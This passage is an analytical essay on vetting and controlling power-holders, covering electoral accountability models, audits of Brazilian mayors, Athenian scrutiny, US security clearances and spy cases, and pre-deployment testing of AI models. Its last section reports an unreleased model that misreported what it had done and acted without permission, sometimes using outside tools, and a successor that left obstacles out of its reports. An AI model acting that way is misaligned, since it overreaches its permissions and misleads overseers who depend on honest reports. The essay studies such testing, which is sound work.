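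Some mayors are honest and always serve the voters. A corrupt mayor gets a chance to steal an amount *r* in his first term, and the size of *r* is a matter of luck. If he steals, voters notice that they got nothing and replace him. If he behaves, they keep him. A second term is worth *μ* to him, the average amount he could steal in it, plus *E*, the pleasure of holding office. He discounts both by *δ* because they come later. So he behaves whenever

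$$r \le \delta(\mu + E)$$

Let *λ* be the share of corrupt mayors who behave for this reason, and *π* the share of candidates who are honest. Among mayors who behaved well in their first term, the share who really are honest is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\lambda}$$

If no corrupt mayor behaves, this share is 100%, and the election is a perfect test. If all of them behave, it is *π*, and voters have learned nothing. The table shows the results when half of all candidates are honest, voters replace any mayor they catch with a random challenger, and no mayor faces another election after the second term.

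| Rule and response | Honest conduct, first term | Honest conduct, second term |
|---|---|---|
| No re-election | 50% | 50% |
| Re-election, no corrupt mayor behaves | 50% | 75% |
| Re-election, a third of them behave | 67% | 67% |
| Re-election, all of them behave | 100% | 50% |

In the table, voters get the most honest terms when every corrupt mayor behaves in his first term, even though the vote then can't separate corrupt mayors from honest ones. But the table doesn't count the money stolen. If a corrupt mayor can steal far more in his second term than in his first, voters may be better off exposing him early, as the bank would be with its patient thief.

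When a third of corrupt mayors behave honestly in their first term, elections raise honest conduct from 50% to 67% in both terms, by restraining some mayors in the first and removing others before the second. A researcher who compared first-term and second-term mayors would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that elections have no effect.

### Reassuring candidates and forgiving voters

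Voters usually know something about candidates before an election, such as their qualifications. *Candidate traits in elections* (Schnakenberg 2019) shows that this knowledge helps voters choose but can weaken their control over the winner.

Suppose that competent mayors balance the budget 80% of the time and incompetent ones 40% of the time, and that any challenger has a 50% chance of being competent. A mayor with ordinary qualifications also starts at 50%. After a deficit, voters should lower their estimate to 25% and replace her. A mayor with excellent qualifications starts at 90%, and a deficit lowers this only to 75%, which is still better than the challenger. Voters will keep her either way, so she has little reason to work hard to balance the budget.

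Schnakenberg concludes that voters can't commit to voting out well-qualified politicians who produce bad outcomes. So they may sometimes prefer a candidate they think is less likely to be competent, because they will be willing to remove her.

The same problem would affect the personality tests that Althaus and Baumann hope for. If a trusted test certified a candidate's good character, voters would have more reason to excuse a scandal, and if the test was accurate, they would often be right to. But a certified politician would know she could get away with more. How much that matters depends on how much good conduct comes from character rather than fear of losing elections.

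In these examples, politicians know their own quality or can at least guess what voters think of them. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) find in *Accountability and Information in Elections* that a sanction can make it harder for voters to judge politicians' quality even when politicians don't know it themselves and so have nothing to hide. The voter sees only the result of a policy, which depends on the politician's quality, her effort and luck.

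Effort can narrow the gap between good and bad politicians. Ashworth and colleagues give the example of a politician supervising civil servants. One who gets on well with them hardly needs to check their work, while one who doesn't can make up for it by checking everything. The good politician might achieve 60 and the bad one 20 if neither tries hard, but 80 and 70 if both do. Voters get better government when both work hard, but learn less about which politician is better, because luck can easily hide a gap of 10.

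Effort can also widen the gap between good and bad politicians' results. If a politician designs a reform that civil servants must carry out, extra work on the design achieves more when the civil servants want to help that politician. Ashworth and colleagues prove that stronger incentives make it harder for voters to choose good politicians only when effort makes up for low quality. When effort and quality reinforce each other, stronger incentives make politicians work harder and also help voters choose between them.

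They also show that politicians in two societies with identical laws can put in different amounts of effort. What voters expect of a politician affects how they interpret her results, which affects how hard it is worth her working. So a country that copies another's election rules may not get the same conduct from its politicians.

### When voters can choose well and watch little

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge thinks that demands for accountability and transparency rest on an assumption that representatives' interests conflict with their constituents'. She describes an alternative in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008). If a candidate already wants what the voters want and has a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence, voters can elect her and then put fairly little effort into monitoring her.

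The more likely voters and their representative are to share aims, the more sense it makes to put effort into choosing her rather than monitoring and punishing her. Choosing well is also more efficient when the representative will face decisions nobody can foresee, is hard to monitor and has to act flexibly. She must still account to voters for what she does, but more through explanation and discussion than through penalties. Mansbridge says political scientists proposed this model in the early 1960s and neglected it after the 1970s, even though the data seemed to show that it often predicted better than the model based on sanctions.

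Most of her conditions correspond to a term in the earlier rule that a constraint is worth imposing when *qeL* > *c*. Shared aims and a good reputation mean that few holders are bad, so *q* is low. If the job is hard to monitor, a constraint prevents little of the harm, so *e* is low. If the job needs flexibility, a constraint gets in the way, so *c* is high. But none of the conditions limits *L*, the damage a bad holder can do. A trade negotiator and a general planning a campaign both face unpredictable decisions out of public view, but trusting the general's reputation alone would be much riskier.

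The case for relying on reputation is also weaker when officials are hard to monitor. If voters can't see what someone does in office, they probably couldn't see much of what she did in similar jobs before, and they will be slow to notice if she changes.

Choosing well also requires good people to run. Gagliarducci and Nannicini (2013) found that higher pay for Italian mayors improved performance, and Aruoba and colleagues report that most of the improvement came from attracting more competent people rather than from making mayors more eager to keep the job. However, *Challenger entry and electoral accountability* (Morrier, 2025) cites work by Izzo showing that the prospect of being held accountable can deter good candidates from running during a crisis, when they have the most to offer.

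### American governors

Term limits help researchers separate the incentive effect of elections from the selection effect, because officials who can't run again have no votes to win. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose used differences in term limits between American states in a 2011 paper, whose method Aruoba and colleagues describe. A governor limited to one term and a first-term governor who may run again have both won one election, so any difference between them should come from the incentive. A governor limited to one term and a governor in her second and final term both lack the incentive, but voters have had an extra chance to reject the second-term governor, so any difference between them should come from selection. Alt and his co-authors could not reject the hypothesis that the two effects were the same size.

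However, the second-term governor has also had four more years in power. She may have learned the job, which would make the effect of selection look stronger than it is, or become complacent, which would make it look weaker. The comparison measures all these effects combined.

Aruoba and colleagues first compared governors' performance, measured by job approval ratings, between first and second terms in states with a two-term limit. First-term governors did no better than second-term ones, with a difference of less than a point in the monthly and yearly data. Governors who won re-election had ratings five to six points higher in their first term than in their second, but this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged ratings over whole terms.

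They suspected that discipline and selection were cancelling each other out, as in the table's example, so they estimated a model that separates the two. In the model, "good" governors always work hard, and "bad" ones do so only if it helps them. They estimate that 52% of governors are good. The chance of a second term makes 27% of the bad ones work hard in their first, which raises the share of all first-term governors who work hard by 13 percentage points. Compared with a one-term limit, a two-term limit improves voters' welfare by 4.2%. About two-thirds of that gain comes from discipline and the rest from selection. Selection would be about as strong as discipline if bad governors didn't imitate good ones.

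Better monitoring alone would add little. If voters could see exactly how hard a governor worked, the share of bad governors who made an effort would rise from 27% to 42%, but voters' welfare would rise by only 0.5%. One reason is that luck affects elections and on average favours the incumbent, so a lazy governor may still be re-elected. Another is that bad governors who work hard are harder to weed out. If effort were fully visible and luck played no part in elections, all bad governors would work hard and welfare would rise by 4.8%. By the same logic, an audit does little if the people who read it don't act on it.

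These estimates can't show whether power corrupts, because the model assumes, as the revelation view does, that good governors stay good and bad ones stay bad. If a conscientious governor slackened in her fifth year because power had changed her, the model would classify her as a bad governor who had been pretending. Approval ratings also measure only voters' opinions of a governor's performance, and a popular governor may still be taking bribes.

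### Brazilian mayors in their last term

Ferraz and Finan used audits of Brazilian municipalities to measure theft directly. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to check how the municipality had spent federal money. Since a constitutional change in 1997, mayors had been able to serve two consecutive terms but not three. Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare 270 municipalities whose mayors could run again with 206 whose mayors couldn't.

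The auditors found at least one case of corruption in 79% of the towns. The researchers defined corruption as fraud in public purchasing, diversion of funds or payment of inflated prices. In Itapetinga, the town hall announced each call for bids to supply school lunches an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

Corruption accounted for 5.5% of audited funds under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, who could not seek re-election. After allowing for differences between towns and mayors, Ferraz and Finan estimate that mayors who can seek re-election steal 27% less. A second-term mayor takes about $55,000 more from federal transfers that average $2 million. Nearly all the difference comes from corrupt purchasing, and direct diversion of funds is about the same in both groups.

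The simplest explanation is that first-term mayors behave better because they want to win re-election. They couldn't count on it, as only 40% of mayors had won re-election since the rules changed. But second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors in other ways, and Ferraz and Finan tested whether several of these differences could explain the gap.

- Towns that re-elect their mayors might be more corrupt to begin with. So they compared towns where the mayor had barely won re-election with towns where the mayor had barely lost, and the result held.
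- Re-elected mayors might be abler politicians and therefore abler thieves. But they also stole more than first-term mayors who later won re-election themselves.
- Mayors might learn to steal with practice. The gap remained when the researchers compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had equally long political experience.

The study can't entirely rule out learning or the corrupting effect of power as explanations, because a second-term mayor has both lost the incentive of re-election and held the office for longer. Comparing mayors with similar political experience helps to separate these effects, but years on a town council may not change a person as much as years as mayor.

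Incentives explain some of the other results better than a change of character does. The gap was larger where elections were competitive. Less visible failings, such as storing medicines badly, didn't depend on whether the mayor could run again. First-term mayors were also better at attracting federal money for public works, and their lead grew as the election approached, which is hard to explain by a slow change in character.

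Second-term mayors were 9 percentage points worse than first-term mayors in towns without local media, but not much worse in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. This is hard to interpret because, if voters need information to punish a mayor, the threat of losing an election should work best where there are reporters. Voters in towns without local media may have judged mayors by whether promised schools and roads were built. Reporters and prosecutors may also have restrained mayors in both terms, so the prospect of re-election made less difference.

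The revelation view is that the last-term mayors were always willing to steal but waited until they had less to lose. This fits most of the evidence, but it also means that the first election failed to screen them out, and so did the second, held after voters had watched them for four years.

### Audits

Audits can improve both vetting and constraint. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) compared Brazilian towns that a lottery selected for audit before the 2004 elections with towns it selected afterwards. Publishing the results significantly affected whether corrupt mayors won re-election. The earlier audits gave voters evidence about their mayor's character that no campaign would have provided.

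An audit may also deter the next mayor from corruption. In *Do government audits reduce corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan studied how audits affected later corruption in towns. They describe effects on selection, since voters can reward good mayors and punish bad ones, and on discipline, since a mayor who has seen one audit may think another more likely. The average town in their sample received R$15 million a year in federal transfers, and they estimate that officials diverted 30% of audited funds. This share is far higher than in the earlier study of mayors, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on what researchers count as diversion. Including the effect on neighbouring towns, the audits reduced corruption by R$567,135 per town per year, about an eighth of the estimated diversion. Most of the reduction seems to have come from officials' fear of penalties other than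 losing an election, such as prosecution.

In an experiment on Indonesian village road projects, published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken isolated the effect of expecting an audit. Randomly chosen villages were told before building began that government auditors would definitely check their work. Engineers later estimated what each road should have cost. Less money went missing in the villages that expected an audit. Inviting more residents to meetings about the spending made little difference on average. But officials facing an audit gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to treat as theft.

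Because the villages were chosen at random, neither self-selection nor drift can explain the difference. The difference is good evidence that fear of detection changes conduct, whichever view of power is right. The hiring of relatives suggests that some officials were still looking for ways to profit.

Announcing audits in advance may weaken vetting. If mayors know that auditors will come before the election, more of the corrupt ones will behave until then, and more will win a second term. In the model, *λ* rises and voters learn less from good behaviour. A surprise audit reveals more about mayors because it catches those who would have behaved if warned, while an announced one prevents more theft during the term. A lottery does some of both, since mayors know that an audit could come but not whether it will.

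### How long should an official stay?

A term limit protects voters from an official who has changed for the worse or become too well connected to remove. But it means every official who reaches the limit serves a last term without worrying about re-election.

Let *m* be the extra loss in a last term because the official can't run again, and let *d* be the extra loss that each further term adds through drift or entrenchment. If everyone serves the maximum of *T* terms, the average extra loss per term is

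$$\frac{m}{T} + \frac{d(T-1)}{2}$$

A longer limit makes fewer terms last terms, but it gives drift more time to build up. If *m* is 1.9% of public funds, the raw gap between Brazil's first-term and second-term mayors, the best limit is three terms when *d* is 0.5% and six terms when *d* is 0.1%.

Those figures assume that the Brazilian gap comes entirely from the lost incentive. On that assumption, if there were no drift at all, there should be no term limit. If the gap came entirely from drift instead, *m* would be zero, *d* would be the full 1.9%, and the best limit would be a single term. Audits are useful under either explanation, but the best term limit depends heavily on why second-term mayors steal more.

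The evidence suggests that both numbers are above zero. Ferraz and Finan's checks make it likely that a lost incentive explains much of the gap they found. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017) studied the effect of time in office on public contracts in Italian towns. They compared towns where the mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost, and also used a reform that introduced a two-term limit but gave sitting mayors the chance of an extra term. The longer a mayor stayed in office, the worse the deal the town got from its contracts. They think time in office may gradually lead to collusion between officials and local firms.

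Long tenure can make corruption worse even if it doesn't change a mayor's character. A mayor needs time to find out which builders will return a favour, and the builders need time to learn that they can trust him. An equally greedy mayor in his first year would have fewer such partners. Term limits break up these relationships whether or not the mayor has changed, though his successor may inherit some of them.

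Aruoba and colleagues report that Sieg and Yoon (2017) estimated whether term limits for American governors help or harm voters overall. In their model, governors differ in competence and ideology, and those who want another term move their fiscal policy closer to what voters want. They find that a two-term limit makes voters up to 6% worse off than unlimited re-election, unless long tenure itself does enough harm, such as voters growing tired of a politician.

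Shorter terms are another way to control officials, and the one Madison preferred. But a short horizon can discourage useful work. The Argentine Congress twice assigned its members terms of different lengths at random, and Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) found that members with longer terms worked harder, apparently because they had longer to benefit from their effort. In a model by Campante, Chor and Do (2009), politicians who doubt that they will stay in office steal more while they can.

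Term limits remove the incentive of re-election, but other penalties, such as prosecution, can make up for some of it. Only 12% of the Brazilian mayors who were in their second term in 2001–2004 won the office back in 2008, after the required break, and only 9% ran for higher office, so few had much of a political career left to protect. Yet in towns with a public prosecutor, these second-term mayors were not much more corrupt than mayors who could run again.

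## Background checks that are repeated

Classical Athens barred most officials from holding the same post twice, so it couldn't rely on the hope of re-election to keep them honest. It examined officials before they took office, voted on them during the year, and audited them at the end. The American systems for guarding state secrets and nuclear weapons also screen people at entry and check them again later. Their records of people who became spies are rare evidence on whether people who betray their trust were untrustworthy when they entered or became so later.

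### Three checks in Athens

Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* describes how the checks worked in the fourth century BC, when a lottery filled most civil posts. The first was the *dokimasia*, or scrutiny. An examiner asked a future archon (one of the nine senior magistrates) who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tomb and household shrines were, whether he treated his parents well and paid his taxes, and whether he had served on required military campaigns. Witnesses had to confirm the answers. Phillips explains in *Lysias 16* that the examiner then asked if anyone wished to accuse the candidate, who could reply with a speech. A candidate who lost the vote that followed could not take office, though by Aristotle's time he could appeal from the Council to a law court.

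None of these questions tests whether the man could do the job. Some bear on his character, but only on whether he had met a citizen's ordinary duties. Accusers could go further. Lysias wrote a speech for a candidate named Mantitheus, whose accusers said he had served in the cavalry under an oligarchy. In the speech, Mantitheus claims that candidates should account for their whole lives. He had a good war record to talk about, so he may have said this more to help his case than because the law required it. A demanding examination would have defeated the purpose of a lottery, which was to give ordinary citizens a turn.

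The second check came ten times a year, when the Assembly voted on whether officials were doing their jobs properly. A general who lost this vote stood trial. He was fined or otherwise punished if convicted, and returned to command if acquitted. The Assembly could act quickly on a suspicion because a court would hear the evidence before the dismissal became final.

The third check was the *euthynai*, the audit on leaving office. All officials gave accounts to a board of auditors, who brought them before a court. An official who had embezzled money or taken bribes had to pay ten times the amount. At that rate, anyone who thought the chance of conviction was above 10% would expect to lose money by stealing. Other citizens then had a few days to bring complaints about anything else the official had done. The Athenians seem to have relied more on holding officials to account soon after they acted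 than on predicting how they would behave.

### From periodic to continuous checks

The United States puts much more effort into the check at entry. People who work with classified information need a security clearance, usually Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Investigators look into the applicant's past, more thoroughly for the higher levels, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether the applicant seems reliable enough. Adjudicators apply 13 guidelines, which cover areas including allegiance to the United States, foreign ties, debts, alcohol, drugs, crime, sexual behaviour, mental disorders, misuse of computers and past security violations. An applicant with a problem in one of these areas may still pass if the circumstances make it less worrying.

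Under the older system, investigators rechecked people with Top Secret clearances every five years, and people with lower clearances every ten or fifteen. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) discusses several weaknesses of this schedule. An employee who got into trouble soon after one check could go years before the next, and some people with serious problems left before their next one. Employees also knew roughly when to expect a check, and earlier research on military programmes had recommended random ones.

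A predictable check could provoke a crime. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer with access to secret stealth technology, fell into debt in 1984 after his marriage failed. He was afraid that his next reinvestigation would uncover the debts and he would lose his clearance and his job, so he tried to sell documents to the Soviet Union. The FBI intercepted him, and he received two life sentences. An employee in his position might have asked for help if he had expected to get it rather than be dismissed. The government runs assistance programmes for troubled employees, but Herbig and Wiskoff report that many employees doubt the promise of confidentiality.

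Continuous vetting replaces checks on fixed dates with automated searches. Herbig and Wiskoff described a version under development in which computers would keep checking criminal, credit and travel records, and a worrying entry could trigger a full investigation at any time. Such checks became part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of government vetting that began in 2018. Officials who confirm a problem may help the employee deal with it, or suspend or revoke the clearance, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems*. The main investigating agency had more than 3.8 million people under continuous vetting in 2023.

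The senior officials who run the reform announced in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) that they had enrolled the whole national security workforce and expected to finish enrolling people in less sensitive "public trust" posts later that year. But *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributes slower progress to delays in a new computer system meant to support every stage of vetting. The Defense Department has been developing the system since 2016, and Collins (2026), in *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program*, reports that auditors were still finding gaps in its schedule in February 2026.

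Agencies have also missed their time limits for nearly every stage of the clearance process. GAO found that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The first goal in the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) is to get people into their jobs faster. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026) lists planned changes, including wider continuous vetting and more interim Secret clearances, granted with the help of automated rules. An interim clearance lets someone start before the full investigation ends. This is reasonable if most problems develop later and show up in records. It offers less protection against someone who already intends to spy, since that person may have a clean record and needs only to gain access.

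### Did they plan it from the start?

The Defense Department set up a research centre, now known as PERSEREC, after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, who had sold Navy codes to the Soviet Union for many years. Its researchers keep a database of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people. When they began spying, 138 of them, about two-thirds, held a clearance and so had already passed a check. Another 62 did not hold one, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

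Few of the spies in the two studies seem to have sought a clearance in order to spy. Neither study gives a total, but together they describe at least seven people who had agreed to spy, planned to, or were already spying before they got the access they wanted.

- Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. She then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years.
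- A Cuban official told Kendall Myers to find a job with access to secrets, and he eventually got a Top Secret clearance at the State Department.
- Edward Buchanan offered secrets to the Soviets and East Germans while he was still an Air Force student. He had none yet, but planned to start once his clearance came through.
- James Clark had been spying for ten years when he lied on his application in 1986 and received a Secret clearance. Theresa Squillacote and Glenn Souther were also spying when they applied for and got theirs.

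Seven out of 209 is about 3%. Herbig and Wiskoff, who studied 150 cases, also concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy.

This doesn't show that the others changed for the worse. A recruit may have no plan to spy and still be someone who would do it for enough money. Walker had burglary convictions before he joined the Navy. Roderick Ramsay robbed a bank the year he enlisted in the Army, and later sold NATO's defence plans. Both cases fit the revelation view, and a stricter entry check might have kept both men out.

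Jeffrey Carney's case looks more like drift. An Air Force sergeant in Berlin, he was unhappy and isolated as a gay man in a hostile workplace. He asked his supervisors to take away his clearance, but he would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counselling and left him in the job. East German agents offered him friendship, and he gave them secrets for six years. Benjamin Bishop turned much later in life. He was 59, a retired Army officer working as a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, when he met a 27-year-old Chinese student at a conference. They became lovers, and he passed her information about nuclear war plans.

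Herbig and Wiskoff conclude from such cases that people change, and that acts they once found unthinkable can become attractive. But a debt or a love affair can also change what someone stands to gain without changing their character. The researchers found that 27% of the 150 spies had gone through a divorce, bereavement or other upheaval in the months before they began spying. They admit that most people face such an upheaval over a similar period, and they have no comparable figures for employees who stayed loyal.

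The warning signs have the same weakness. Of the 150 spies, 80% showed at least one of the problems listed in the guidelines, but so do many people who never spy. In 1985, the worst year on record, 35 known spies were active and the Defense Department had 4.3 million people with clearances. If all 35 were among them, and 80% of spies and 20% of everyone else had a listed problem, investigators would have had to look at about 31,000 people with problems to find one spy. With ten times as many spies, the number would still have been about 3,000.

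### The spies nobody caught

The database contains only people whose cases became public, including some who were never prosecuted but against whom there was clear evidence. Prosecution policy changed in the 1970s, which helps to explain why so many more cases appear afterwards. As Heuer notes in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, nobody can know how many spies remain undiscovered.

The spies who get caught are probably not typical. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports on an earlier set of 148 cases, in which the authorities stopped almost 40% of volunteers before they passed anything on, but only 7% of recruits. A volunteer has to find a foreign buyer, often by approaching an embassy that the FBI is watching. A recruit may have professional help. Montes and Velazquez travelled to Cuba on false passports, where their training included practice for lie detector tests. People who enter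 government to spy are more likely to have such help, so the known cases probably include too few of them.

As a rough illustration, if the authorities eventually expose 60% of the people who turn later but only 10% of those who planned to spy from the start, the seven known planners would imply 70 in total, and the other 202 known spies would imply about 337 who turned later. Planners would then make up about 17% of all spies instead of 3%. Turning later would still be much more common, but the entry check would have let in many more planners than the public record suggests.

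The successes of vetting are also hard to see. Applicants who fail never get the chance to spy, so the small number of spies known to have joined with that intention could mean that few such people exist or that the investigation keeps most of them out. It is just as hard to know how many spies lose their access at a later check. David Boone, an Army code analyst, had been selling secrets for about two years when a reinvestigation in 1990 turned up his debts. The Army withdrew his access as a security risk, but nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998.

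Other spies passed their repeat background checks. Clyde Conrad kept his Top Secret clearance in 1978, three years after he began spying, although he had money he couldn't have earned and often worked late alone in the vault. James Hall passed two reinvestigations while living lavishly on what the Soviets and East Germans paid him. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that looking for spies is the job of counterintelligence officers, not background investigators, and that the two ask different questions.

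The database contains only spies, so it can't show what share of cleared employees become untrustworthy each year, which the earlier worked example set at 3%. It supports checking employees again later, but doesn't show how often to do so.

### Two people at the weapon

People who work with American nuclear weapons come under a separate scheme, the Personnel Reliability Program. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), they must be dependable, alert, technically competent and able to adapt to changes and emergencies. They also need emotional stability, integrity, sound judgement, loyalty and a positive attitude to nuclear weapons duty. The programme therefore tests whether people are fit to work as well as whether they can be trusted.

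Under older Air Force rules, a commander certifies people before they start nuclear duties and can withdraw the certification later. Other agencies on the base must have a way to tell the commander about anything that might disqualify someone. A commander who often sees a technician may notice exhaustion or distress that a credit file wouldn't show. But the commander has to act on these signs, which Carney's supervisors failed to do.

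A second rule limits even certified people. At least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Each must know the procedures well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who doesn't understand the work can't serve as the second person.

If a technician starts drinking heavily, the reliability programme can remove him before he next touches a weapon. It can also remove two such technicians who might otherwise work together. It misses someone who hides his problems, or who has none until the day he acts. The two-person rule can stop him without anyone judging his character, and it also catches honest mistakes. But it can't stop him from selling secrets from home, and it fails if his partner helps him or isn't paying attention. Colleagues twice walked in on Carney while he was photographing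 secret documents, and they apologised for disturbing him.

The two safeguards strengthen each other. If a share *q* of workers would misuse a weapon, and commanders pair people independently, the chance that both members of a pair would do so is *q*². If *q* is one in 1,000, that chance is one in a million. If better vetting halves *q*, the risk from someone working alone falls by half, while the risk from a pair falls by three-quarters.

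The two people in a pair may not be independent, though. Of the 87 people in Herbig's database whom someone else recruited, 30 were recruited by friends or family, and Walker and Conrad both built spy rings this way. Someone who can choose his partner has a good chance of getting around the rule, so commanders can make it more reliable by changing the pairs often.

Requiring two people for every task would be too expensive for most secret work, but other limits also depend more on the post than on the person. Herbig and Wiskoff criticise the clearance system for concentrating on individuals and neglecting the risks of particular jobs. Their example is the Marine Corps, which used to post inexperienced guards to embassies in the Eastern Bloc. After a guard in Moscow gave secrets to the Soviets, it sent only guards who had already worked at another embassy.

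### Waiting for a trace

Automated checks can find only what people leave in records. If a spy leaves a trace *a* years after turning, and investigators check every *T* years, the average time before they find it is

$$a + \frac{T}{2}$$

If a spy runs up suspicious debts or starts to overspend after a year, replacing five-yearly checks with continuous ones cuts the average time to detection from three and a half years to one. If the spy shows no such signs for ten years, the average falls only from twelve and a half years to ten. These figures assume that investigators recognise the signs when they see them. Kendall Myers usually memorised documents or took notes, and he returned the few documents he brought home the next morning. He and his wife spied for about 30 years. In Herbig's database, 56 of the 209 people spied for at least five years.

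During that time, the spy has the same access as an honest colleague. Heuer warns that computer databases have greatly increased how much one person can take, so a spy may now do more damage in a month than an earlier one did in years. An employee who can copy a whole database in an afternoon may have finished before anything changes in the records that a repeated check would examine. A cap on how much one person can copy would reduce the loss even if nobody suspected the employee.

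## Testing AI systems before they are given power

If advance vetting works for any power-holder, it should work for AI systems, because developers can come much closer to observing how they would use power before they have it. Background investigators can't watch applicants handle secrets before they have any, so they study debts, travel and friendships. AI developers can put a model in charge of a simulated company, record everything it does, and then run the same scenario again with one detail changed.

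### Abilities and behaviour

Before an AI model is deployed, capability tests measure skills that could be dangerous, such as finding security flaws in software. Alignment tests measure how the model behaves, such as whether it stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work.

A high score on a capability test usually leads to tighter constraints rather than rejection. OpenAI grades its models' hacking skills, and the top grade is Critical. A model reaches it if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI's rules then require safeguards during development and call for a halt to further development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

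In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the level, and it released the model that month with stronger protections. Similarly, an army accepts engineers who are skilled with explosives but controls who can enter the explosives store.

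### A rejected model

OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model behaved worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* carries the interview.

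The same model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. The model's tendency to exceed its limits may therefore have had the same source as its ability to finish hard tasks. Bendahan and colleagues warned that screening people can run into the same problem.

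OpenAI made the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new models, so this test could stop a release even when that was inconvenient. But OpenAI wrote the test, set the pass mark and judged the result. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain also said the company holds models it releases to users to a particularly high standard. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release.

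A developer can alter a rejected model and test it again, which nobody can do with a rejected applicant. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. This is an advantage if the new training removes the fault. If it doesn't, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a test catches 80% of flawed models and a developer submits three equally flawed versions in turn. The chance that at least one gets through is

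$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Leaving out an obstacle is less serious than misreporting an action, but it is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that led to GPT-6.1's failure.

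### Fifty copies of one candidate

In the earlier screening example, 2.4% of the people who passed the test would have abused power. Suppose a government instead fills its 50 offices with copies of one AI model, and after testing there is a 2.4% chance that the model has a serious defect. The copies have the same weights, so all of them have the defect or none do.

| | 50 people | 50 copies of one model |
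|---|---|---|
| Expected number of bad office-holders | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance that at least one is bad | 70% | 2.4% |
| Chance that most are bad | practically zero | 2.4% |
| Chance that all are bad | practically zero | 2.4% |

Copies of one AI system are much safer than a group of people where a single bad office-holder can cause a disaster, but less safe where an abuse needs a majority.

Safeguards such as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons work best when people fail independently. Copies of an AI model share the same defects, so if a model has a one in 1,000 chance of a defect, the chance that two copies both have it is also one in 1,000, rather than the one in a million it would be if they failed independently.

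Copies of an AI system can behave differently because they receive different instructions and information. A defect that shows only in rare circumstances might appear in just one copy in a given year, but an attacker who identified those circumstances could create them for every copy at once. An advantage of shared defects is that developers who find one in any copy know that all the others have it, whereas investigators who catch one spy learn little about the other employees.

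The other big advantage over human vetting is that an AI system can be tested many times. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below one in 1,000, since at that rate testers would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That would be an extraordinary amount of evidence about a person, but it is less impressive for a model that handles a million such tasks a day, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures daily. The estimate also applies only to situations like those in the tests.

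### Making a model king

A model that behaves well among equals may not do so when given power over them. Borah (2026) tested this in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* using SovSim, a simulation based on a 2011 experiment with human players.

Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 a round. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, so the group can take half the pool every round without shrinking it. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses and the game ends. In each round, a player who takes *z* when the group leaves *R* earns

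$$\frac{z}{3} + \frac{R}{4}$$

Taking another dollar therefore earns the taker a third of a dollar but costs every player, including the taker, a quarter of a dollar. A greedy player gains slightly in the current round, at the expense of the other players and of later rounds.

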